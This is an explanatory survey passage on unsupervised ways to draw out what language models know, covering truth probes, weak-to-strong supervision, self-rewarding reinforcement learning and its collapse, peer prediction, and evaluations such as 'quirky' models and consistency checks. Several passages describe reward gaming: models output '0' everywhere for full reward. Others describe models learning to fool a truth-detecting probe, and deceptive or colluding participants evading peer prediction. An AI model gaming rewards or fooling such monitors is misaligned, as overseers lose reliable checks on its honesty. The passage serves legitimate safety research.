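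This result is striking because comparing numbers has little to do with malware. The malware data did contain a possible shortcut, since a weaker model had written at least one step in 58 percent of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. But a probe trained only on number comparisons could not have learned that pattern, so its success more likely reflects something general about how the larger model represents truth.

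With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, however, the same kind of probe scored only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data. The easy-to-hard probe also followed political leaning instead of accuracy on the PolitiFact statements. Adding more easy datasets made little difference in early tests on maths problems with distracting features. So correct labels on easy questions don't reliably stop a probe from following the wrong feature on harder ones.

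### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Another option is to label the hard questions themselves and accept that many labels will be wrong. The 2023 study of weak-to-strong generalization tested this with a weak model in place of human supervisors. As *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* recounts, GPT-4, trained on labels from the much less capable GPT-2, outperformed GPT-2 on a range of language tasks. Training had to stop early to keep the stronger model from overfitting to GPT-2's labels. Training it first on unlabelled text related to the task also helped.

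The 2026 paper offers a mathematical explanation. It represents a model's prompt and response as a list of numbers, x, and assumes that the correct reward is a sum over different tasks:

r*(x) = r₁(θ₁ · x) + r₂(θ₂ · x) + …

Each task depends on one direction. The strong model's earlier training has narrowed the options to a small set that contains the right one. The weak model has learned roughly the right direction for a single task. The paper proves that training on the weak model's outputs lets the strong model find this direction efficiently without losing what it learned about other tasks. This supports the idea that weak labels draw out knowledge the strong model already has.

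In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions, the strong model had to search only 128 of them. After 10,000 training steps, many of the relevant parts of the network had an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary training on the correct reward for the same task was still incomplete after 20 million steps, and had changed parts of the network that represented another task. The advantage of training with the weak model came mainly from choosing training inputs relevant to the task and transforming the weak model's outputs before using them.

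The theorem gives limited support for supervising superhuman models. The guaranteed error can't fall below the largest of three quantities: the weak model's prediction error, the error in the direction it has learned, and the share of training inputs that belong to other tasks. The proof also requires all three to be small from the start. The strong model surpasses the weak model in that it learns the task and keeps its other abilities, but the theorem doesn't show that it becomes more accurate at the task. People who label superhuman questions may do little better than chance, like the annotators who guessed the gender of bloggers. The proof doesn't cover that case, and it applies to two-layer networks, not language models.

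### Combining labels with an unsupervised search

Labels for easy questions and logical consistency on hard ones might each compensate for a weakness in the other. An unsupervised search looks at the hard questions directly but may find an irrelevant feature. Easy labels point to a relevant feature, but it may not carry over. Canavan and colleagues therefore trained probes on a weighted sum of two losses:

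L = L(labels on easy questions) + w · L(CCS on hard questions)

where w sets the weight of the unsupervised part. This resembles semi-supervised learning, an established technique in which a model learns from a small labelled dataset and a large unlabelled one. Here the two datasets differ in difficulty instead of size.

A feature now has to pass both tests. A probe for political leaning may be consistent on the hard questions, but it shouldn't predict which of two numbers is larger. There is also no reason to expect a probe that learned only a trick for comparing numbers to give consistent answers about politics.

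The combined methods, including the ensembles weighted with easy labels, sometimes did better than the existing ones, but none was reliable across the challenges. One possible reason is that a single probe can mix several features. It could use one direction to separate larger numbers from smaller ones and another to separate left-wing statements from right-wing ones, and get a low loss on both datasets without representing truth in general. Labels from a wider range of easy questions would make such mixtures harder to fit. A feature for human belief could still pass both tests, though, because people answer the easy questions correctly and can be consistently wrong about the hard ones.

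## What happens when a model trains on its own judgement?

CCS fits a probe to a language model without changing the model, and ICM normally settles on a set of labels before training starts. A developer can also use the model's judgement as a reward, so that the model repeatedly answers questions, scores its own answers and trains on the scores. This is riskier than finding the model's view once. A signal might score 90 percent of a model's present answers correctly and still become useless, because training pushes the model towards answers that the signal wrongly scores highly, as RLHF did with the mistakes of human raters.

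### Rewarding agreement

The simplest signal is a majority vote over the model's own answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call their version test-time reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. The model attempts each question many times, usually 64.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one.
3. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise.
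4. The training algorithm makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
5. The updated model attempts the questions again, and a new vote replaces the old one.

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the test questions themselves, without the answers. The table gives the accuracy of a single attempt, in percent, before and after training. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

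| | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The gains in mathematics are large, especially for the Qwen model. But later researchers found that Qwen models improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness, so the smaller Llama gains may be a better guide to how well the method works.

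On AIME, the majority answer was right only 37 percent of the time at the start, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose ten attempts are all wrong and only two of them agree. The vote wrongly rewards those two but correctly gives the other eight nothing. The 92 percent figure is less impressive than it looks, because the model was right on only about 13 percent of its attempts. A signal that never rewarded anything would have taught the model nothing, but it would have been correct about 87 percent of the time.

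### Rewarding confidence

Other signals need only one attempt, because they measure how sure the model is of each token it writes. Let π_t be the model's probabilities for the token at position t, and |y| the number of tokens in the answer. One signal rewards low entropy, where entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities:

r(entropy) = −(1/|y|) Σ H(π_t), with H(π) = −Σ π(v) log₂ π(v)

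If the model gives two possible tokens 50 percent each, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives them 90 and 10 percent, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the reward is higher. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called Intuitor, which instead rewards self-certainty:

r(self-certainty) = (1/|y|) Σ KL(U ‖ π_t)

Here U gives every token the same probability, and KL measures how far the model's probabilities are from U. In the example with two tokens, self-certainty is 0 for the even split and about 0.74 bits for the uneven one. The paper reports that Intuitor did as well on mathematics as training with correct answers, and sometimes carried over better to other tasks, such as writing code.

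*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that, under certain assumptions, training on either signal reduces the model's entropy. Neither signal uses the correct answer, so the training helps only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

### How a wrong answer becomes unanimous

Suppose a model answers a question wrongly in the same way 45 percent of the time, correctly 35 percent of the time, and in various other ways the remaining 20 percent. The wrong answer wins the vote. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the odds of the winning answer. After k rounds, the odds of the wrong answer are

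(0.45 / 0.55) × 2ᵏ

and the other answers share what is left in their original proportions.

| Rounds of training | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 35% |
| 1 | 62% | 24% |
| 3 | 87% | 8% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The average reward equals the winning answer's share, so a developer without labels would see the reward climb from 0.45 to almost 1 but would not see accuracy fall to almost zero. If the right answer had started with 45 percent, the same process would have made the model almost always right.

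The doubling is a simplification, but *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for a reward that favours the model's most probable answer. Training drives that answer's probability to 1, whether or not it is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and so wins a larger share of the next vote. Chance plays some part early on. With 64 attempts, the right answer in the example would win the first vote about one time in six, and training could then reinforce it instead.

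*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to rewards for confidence. It concludes that all rewards a model derives from its own outputs sharpen its initial preferences. A vote among many attempts by one model can therefore reinforce a misconception that the attempts share.

### Gains followed by collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority votes for longer and tested it on other problems. Its peak accuracy was about double the original model's. With two of the three training sets, the peak matched that of a model trained on correct answers.

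The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about three quarters of what training on correct answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. The reward jumped at the same time, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. This strategy earns the maximum reward, since attempts that always give the same answer always agree.

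*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a stranger example. After 846 steps of training with majority votes on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B gave "0" as its final answer to very different questions and received full reward. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model reached the correct 68.4 grams in its written reasoning, then answered "0". Unsupervised methods are supposed to close the gap between the information a model has and the answer it gives, but here training created that gap.

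Rewarding models for confidence has had similar results. Zhang and colleagues trained several models on competition mathematics, and accuracy usually rose for about 20 steps, or some 2,600 problems. It then fell, in some cases to below where it had started, although Qwen2.5-Math kept improving. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, such as giving answers in the required format, and only a little came from better reasoning. The models also used fewer words like "but" and "wait". A model is typically uncertain around these words, so a reward for low entropy discourages them, but they often mark the point where it reconsiders a mistake.

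Zhang and colleagues found little benefit for models that had already learned to follow instructions. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), by contrast, reports gains for such models across several families and sizes. Some of its largest gains were for mathematics models that scored at or near zero before training because they struggled to follow instructions. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) later tested Intuitor and found that self-certainty could keep rising when accuracy did not.

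He et al. compared many of these methods and found the same rise and fall in all of them. The timing depended mainly on how well the original model's confidence matched its correctness, and much less on engineering choices. They propose using the training step at which a model collapses to estimate, with little compute, how much it would gain from training on correct answers.

Researchers have tried several ways to prevent collapse:

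- **Stopping early.** Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 percent of DAPO, with correct answers, and used it to find the peak. This worked well for other tests too, but it needs labels.
- **Easier questions.** They also trained on the third of the problems where the original model's attempts agreed most, which they could select without labels. Accuracy kept improving over three passes through the data.
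- **Few questions.** Training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 did not cause a collapse. Once all the attempts at a problem agree, none has an above-average reward, so that problem stops changing the model.
- **Rephrased questions.** *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers to a question with answers to a rephrased version. Accuracy stayed stable in experiments where ordinary majority voting declined sharply.
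- **Fixed labels.** The original model labels all the questions once, and its later versions train on those labels.

Results with fixed labels are mixed. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels made training much more stable and gave about the same accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues found that labelling the data only once prevented the collapse they had seen in some runs on large datasets, where accuracy fell to between 50 and 55 percent within one or two passes through the data. But with fixed labels, one of the simple methods did significantly worse on small datasets than it did with repeated labelling, and bootstrapping gained nothing from having more data.

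These remedies mainly address total collapse, which a developer could notice without labels because the model answers "0" to everything. The error in the worked example is harder to notice because the model gives a plausible wrong answer to one question and sensible answers to others. If the model has learned a common misconception, rephrasing the question would probably not help, since people hold the misconception however the question is worded.

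### Why many wrong labels do little harm

The worked example treats one question in isolation, but all questions share the same network. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this sharing explains why majority votes work as well as they do. In their experiments with typical batches of questions, a question's own label accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answer to it. The rest came from the other questions, so wrong labels matter only if many of them push the model in the same direction.

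They compare the update from majority votes with the update from correct answers. Let R be the size of the part that points in a wrong direction, relative to the correct update. For very large batches, if the errors are about as large as the correct updates, R approaches

ε · √(ρₑ / ρ_g)

where ε is the share of questions with a wrong label, ρₑ measures how far the errors on different questions point the same way, and ρ_g measures the same for the correct updates. If the errors are unrelated, ρₑ is zero and they cancel out, however many there are. If they are related, no batch is large enough to remove them.

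The researchers tested this by deliberately corrupting correct rewards and measuring whether the average update still pointed in the right direction. A value of 1 means that it does, 0 that its direction is unrelated to the right one, and a negative value that it points away. When they reversed 20 percent of the rewards at random, the value was 1.01 (estimation error can push it above 1). When they reversed the same share by a rule that penalised long correct answers and rewarded short wrong ones, it fell to 0.29, and at 31 percent it fell to −0.13. Majority votes scored about 1 on all five models tested, so their errors seemed to be specific to each question.

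This helps explain how a model can improve on its own majority vote. Of 66 difficult problems that the original model's majority got wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps of training on other problems. Training on correct answers still worked better, raising the accuracy of the majority answer on MATH-500 from 74.7 to 84.5 percent, compared with 77.2 percent for training on votes. Wilson and colleagues can't fully explain the difference, but they found that errors from successive steps accumulate slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

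Their result is encouraging for mathematics, where a model can go wrong in many ways. It is less encouraging for superhuman questions, because Wilson and colleagues expect self-made labels to fail where errors recur across many questions, as with widely held misconceptions. An off-the-shelf reward model also made errors that shared a direction, although its score of 0.98 was close to 1. Such errors could matter for methods that train an assistant with a learned reward model, as ICM did with Claude 4 Sonnet. Researchers still lack a formal framework for predicting when self-made labels are reliable, according to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

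### Peer prediction

A majority vote rewards an answer for matching other answers. Peer prediction, a method from economics for getting honest reports from people when nobody can check them, rewards an answer for helping to predict other answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer A_t is, before and after reading another participant's answer A_s. The participant that wrote A_s earns

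log Pr(A_t | A_s) − log Pr(A_t)

and its total score adds this up over all the other answers and experts. Suppose the expert first gives A_t a probability of 0.2. If reading A_s raises this to 0.5, the score is log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92. If A_s is useless, the score is 0, and if it misleads the expert into lowering the probability to 0.1, the score is −0.69.

The score can reward a correct answer even when most other answers are wrong. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will make mistakes, but someone who gets it wrong usually can't reconstruct the right solution. The expert can also be much weaker than the participants, since it only has to estimate probabilities.

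The guarantee comes from game theory. Suppose all participants and experts agree on how likely each combination of answers is, and each participant privately knows its own answer. Then honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score.

Models trained on different data won't agree so neatly. A second theorem therefore lets their expectations differ, provided that participants and experts come from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, with probability 1 − δ, if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

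(16(I₀ + L₀) / ε) · log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

where I₀ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, L₀ limits how much expectations differ, ε is the most anyone could gain by lying, and |A| is the number of possible answers. For a question with four options, taking I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,500 participants and as many experts. The theorem shows that such numbers are sufficient, and fewer may work in practice.

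The main training experiment used four copies of Llama 3.1 8B as participants, one of them instructed to deceive, and an expert with only 135 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a judge with 7 billion parameters rate the answers directly. In separate tests, judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert.

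These results are impressive for such a weak supervisor, but three of the four participants in the training experiment were not told to deceive, so an honest answer could be used to predict plenty of other honest answers. The theorems also cover only a participant who lies alone. If all the participants swapped "Yes" and "No", an expert who learned the code could predict one participant's answers from another's just as well. Qiu and colleagues leave such collusion as an open problem.

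More importantly for superhuman questions, "honest" here means that a participant reports its own answer, so participants that have all learned the same misconception can all be honest and still be wrong.

Simpler methods may also work when a few reliable checks are available. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studied settings such as students grading one another's work. It compared many peer prediction schemes with a simpler one that checks each grader against a trusted evaluator some of the time and otherwise gives a fixed reward. The simpler scheme gave stronger incentives for honesty with fewer checks, but it requires a trusted evaluator.

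### Training against a truth detector

A developer could also use a probe such as CCS as the reward, so that the model learns to make statements the probe classifies as true. The probe's score depends on θ · φ(x), its weighted sum of the activations. Training can raise this score by making the model say more true things, or by changing the activations that false statements produce. Adding a multiple c of θ to the activations gives

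θ · (φ(x) + cθ) = θ · φ(x) + c‖θ‖²

which is higher for any positive c, whether x is true or false. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone for this to happen, since training will favour whichever change is easier to learn.

Burns assumed that a model would not shape its internal states to satisfy a truth probe. That is more plausible if the developer fits the probe to a finished model than if the developer trains the model on the probe's score, which could teach the model to fool the probe. Fitting a new probe after training might not solve this problem, because unsupervised methods tend to find whatever stands out most, and training may have made the misleading direction stand out. The developer could instead use the probe only to test finished models. But discarding every model that fails and training another until one passes also selects for models that fool the probe, though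 much more slowly than training on its score.

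## How could the answers be checked?

Developers most need an unsupervised method for questions that nobody can answer, and on those questions they can't measure how accurate it is. Canavan and colleagues therefore warn of silent failures. In their example, a developer uses such a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If the method misses most violations, the developer will see few alarms, just as if there were few violations.

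The obvious check is to test the method on questions with known answers. Burns argued that success there should carry over to questions whose answers are unknown, because a search without labels runs the same way on both. The search does run the same way, but its result also depends on the questions and the model, so a method could pass the test and still fail where the answers are unknown.

Questions that require superhuman ability could differ from test questions in important ways. A popular mistake might be more prominent in the model than the truth, as political leaning was in the experiments with PolitiFact statements. Nearly all the answers might be the same, or some questions might have no answer.

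### Rare cases and questions without answers

The test with computer commands, described earlier, shows the effect of one-sided data. When nearly all the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75 on AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a ranking score.

An AUROC of 0.75 is of little use when malicious commands are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sequences are malicious, and the scores of safe and malicious sequences follow bell curves of equal width. If reviewers accept false alarms on 5 percent of the safe sequences, they would review 495 safe sequences to catch about 24 malicious ones. With an AUROC of 0.87, the best result of the probe trained on number comparisons, they would catch about 48.

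Canavan and colleagues suggest that a developer could first try to balance the data using rough labels from an ordinary prompt, but they point out that these labels could also follow the wrong feature.

The political claims that they mixed with maths solutions stand in for questions without answers. The relative confidence of the methods, which stayed below 60 percent, was close to the 50 percent of a method that treats both kinds alike. To see how close, write G for the maths scores, P for the political scores and X for the mixture. The variance of the mixture is

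Var(X) = ½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (average of G − average of P)²

If the two averages are equal, a relative confidence of 60 percent means that Var(P) is about two thirds of Var(G). The political scores are then spread about 82 percent as widely as the maths scores, so a developer could not use confidence to decide which answers to trust.

The methods failed in different ways. Bootstrapping ranked the maths solutions well but was also confident about politics, while CCS mostly separated the two sources of data. The researchers admit that the mixture is unrealistic and that the sharp contrast between the sources made CCS's failure more likely. A real mix of answerable and unanswerable research questions would look more uniform.

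These results are consistent with Burns's claim that success on human-level questions is evidence about superhuman ones, but they show that the evidence is weak unless the test questions share the difficulties of the superhuman ones. A developer may not know what all those difficulties are.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

Researchers can create a model whose outputs are wrong in a known way and check whether a probe still finds the right answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight models on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For example, when an addition problem comes with the name "Bob", the model accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

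The main test combined two difficulties. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, then applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured how much of the gap between Bob's answers and the correct ones a probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC of probe − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53)

A probe trained on Bob's wrong labels had an average AUROC of 0.53, and one trained on correct labels averaged 0.87. The best probe, which used labels and contrast pairs, scored 0.79.

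| | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe with labels | 75% | – |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA | 54% | 36% |

The last column is more relevant to CCS and PCA, because they leave out labels so that they can train on questions nobody can label. Training on such questions made both methods much worse, and Mallen and colleagues conclude that the methods don't benefit directly from being unsupervised. CCS was also sensitive to wording. With one model, it recovered 67 percent of the gap when all questions had the same format and none of it when the format varied. Ending every prompt with the same question about factual correctness reversed much of this drop.

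The performance of CCS and PCA on Alice's easy questions predicted their performance on Bob's hard ones well. Probes trained with labels were less predictable, and in later layers they sometimes followed the model's wrong output. If this pattern holds for other models, developers could measure accuracy on easy questions to get some warning of failure on hard ones.

The researchers also built an alarm that doesn't require the right answers. They recorded the probe's scores at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual its scores were on new questions. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of 0.95. A developer would still have to decide, without examples of failures, how unusual the scores must be to trigger the alarm.

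*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats the experiment on recurrent networks, which process text differently from most current language models.

Success in this kind of test shows that a probe can recover an answer that the model's output hides. It doesn't show that the probe can go beyond human belief. People know the answers to all these questions, so a probe that tracked what people believe would answer them all correctly. The researchers also trained the models to answer correctly as Alice, which may have made the correct answers easier to find than in an ordinary model.

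### Supervisors who know less than the experts

Another option is to withhold available help from the supervisors. In a sandwiching test, which Mallen and colleagues credit to earlier work by Samuel Bowman and others, the model is more capable than its human supervisors but less capable than the experts who score the result. The supervisors may be amateurs, or experts working under a handicap.

The 2024 experiment on misleading arguments had a similar structure, with hurried raters as the supervisors and readers without a time limit as the experts. The 2025 test with blog posts used the bloggers' own statements about their gender instead of experts.

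If an unsupervised method beats the supervisors in such a test, it has drawn out something they could not have taught the model. But when the golden labels come from experts, a method gets no credit for being right where the experts are wrong. If the experts are wrong about 5 questions in 100, a method that always finds the truth will score 95 percent, while one that perfectly reproduces expert belief will score 100. Researchers might then discard the better method.

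### Errors that anyone can see

People can sometimes show that a system is wrong without knowing the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. Few people could judge its evaluation of a difficult position, but a beginner knows that rotating the board should not change the evaluation if there are no pawns and castling is impossible.

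Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 positions without pawns and compared Leela's ratings of equivalent boards. The ratings differed by more than 0.25 for 0.6 percent of the positions, and more than 0.5 for 0.09 percent, or about 180 positions. When the program examined eight times as many possibilities before each rating, failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

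Random testing also missed many of the worst cases. An algorithm that searched for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many serious failures. As systems improve, their errors may become so rare that only a targeted search can find them.

The researchers applied similar checks to decisions about bail. They gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 suspects, then made each record better or worse. In 78 cases, the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was made worse. The check can reveal a mistake even if nobody knows the right decision, but it doesn't show which of the two decisions is wrong.

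GPT-4's forecasts failed more often. The researchers also tried a prompt that told the model to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. The table shows how often its probabilities broke a rule by a wide margin:

| Rule | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rephrasing a question doesn't change the answer | 12.5% | 17.3% |
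| Two events obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Bayes' rule is P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A), where P(A | B) is the probability of A if B happens. The new prompt greatly reduced the errors it targeted but not the others.

CCS and ICM both search for consistent answers, so it isn't evidence of truth when their answers obey the rule used in the search. A fair check has to use other rules. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* recommends sanity checks based on its experiments, and some of these could work without golden labels. For example, a developer could add a randomly chosen opinion to each question beyond human ability and see whether the answers follow that opinion.

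Even a varied set of checks can expose errors but can't confirm that the answers are true, because a coherent but false set of beliefs passes them all, as discussed earlier with the human simulator.

### Questions that time will settle

Consistency would be more useful if it reliably indicated accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using events from after the models' training data ended. They used 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 based on news articles, all with outcomes known by September 2024.

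They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25, and lower scores are better. They measured inconsistency by how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, this is

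−2 log[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

which is zero when a and b add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.01, the point at which the researchers counted a forecast as inconsistent.

More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9 for some of the ten rules, such as one for conditional probabilities, but other rules were of little use. A developer might therefore be able to use consistency to rank forecasters before anyone knows the outcomes. But the correlation could mean only that more capable models are better at both logic and forecasting.

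Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent. The adjusted forecasts followed the rules used for the adjustment more closely, but they were no more accurate, and no more consistent under other rules. Consistency may therefore be a poor sign of accuracy for a method like ICM, which aims for it, even if it is a useful sign among forecasters that nobody has optimised for it.

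The outcomes are a much better test. Nobody could have labelled these questions during the model's training, and the answers don't come from human opinion. A researcher could fix an unsupervised method in advance, record its answers alongside those of skilled human forecasters, and wait for the outcomes. If the method did better than the forecasters where they disagreed, it would be hard to argue that it had only found what people believe.

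It would take many questions to show that the method forecasts better than people. If the method were right 65 percent of the time and people 60 percent, a simple comparison would need about 750 independent questions for the difference to be twice its standard error. Questions about the same election or war are not independent, so the number needed could be much higher. A poor result would also be hard to interpret, because the model may not have had the information to make a better forecast.

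The questions that take longest to resolve are often the most important. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts for 2028, whose accuracy nobody can measure until then. Fluri and colleagues point out that acting on a forecast can also change the outcome. If a government prevents a crisis because a model predicted it, the prediction will look wrong.

### Models that know only the past

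Researchers could avoid the wait by asking a model trained only on old text about later discoveries. In 1913, for example, geologists already knew of matching fossils and coastlines on opposite sides of the Atlantic, but most did not accept that continents move until the 1960s. If a method applied to a model trained only on text from before 1913 found that continents move, it would have gone beyond the expert opinion of the time.

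*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) studies a cheaper approach: prompting a modern model to answer as if its memory ended on a certain date. This is unsuitable for testing a probe, because the later knowledge stays in the network, where the probe might detect it.

Several groups have instead trained models only on old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on English writing published between 1700 and 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). Another model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on text published before 1931. Its developers wrote in their announcement, *Introducing talkie*, that they were planning a model at the level of GPT-3.

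These models are still weak. Luo and colleagues asked them about historical events and required the correct year and some further detail. The best version of their own model answered correctly for 6.2 percent of the events before its cutoff, and talkie did so for 34.5 percent. On a difficult set of school science questions, the 1913 model got 27.9 percent right, when guessing would get about 25 percent. If a model can't recall what people knew at the time, it is unlikely to have worked out anything new.

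Later knowledge also gets into the training data. The 1913 model had information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced it to a journal that began before 1913 and kept publishing, and whose issues were all listed under its first year in the library catalogue. Talkie could name the US president of 1936. By the strict standard, such leaks affected at most 0.1 percent of later events, but weak models would recall little of what leaked, and a stronger one might reveal more. A single leaked sentence could be enough to make a model appear to discover something it had read.

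Another project takes a model trained on pre-1900 text and gives it evidence about the photoelectric effect, radioactive decay and the radiation of hot objects. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the developer used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason about why the physics of its time can't explain these observations. This version scored 0.58 on the developer's own physics evaluation. The training used hindsight, though, because someone in 1900 would not have known which observations would overturn physics.

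Hindsight could also distort a test of unsupervised methods. If researchers asked only about cases where the experts of 1913 were wrong, a method that reversed expert opinion would get every answer right. The researchers would have to include ideas that experts correctly rejected, such as the "N-rays" that a French physicist claimed to have discovered in 1903.

### Proofs that a computer can check

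In mathematics, a Lean proof can supply a golden label for a question that no person had settled, provided the formal statement matches the question. Researchers therefore don't need to wait or to limit what a model has read. The manuscripts OpenAI published in October 2026 could supply many such questions, as long as the model under test has not seen them. If a probe guessed at random on the 127 problems that had Lean proofs at release, its accuracy would have a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, so 65 percent accuracy would be clearly better than chance.

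Mathematicians often guess correctly whether a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it, so a method that beats chance may still do no better than they do. The most informative cases are proofs that contradict what most mathematicians expected, such as the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Researchers would need to record expert opinion before the proof appears, and there may be too few such cases for a reliable test.

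The sample would also favour questions whose answers a model or a mathematician has proved, which are probably easier than those that remain open. A model trained on formal proofs has also directly practised telling correct steps from incorrect ones, so a method that works on proofs might still fail on forecasts or policy, where the model has had no such training.
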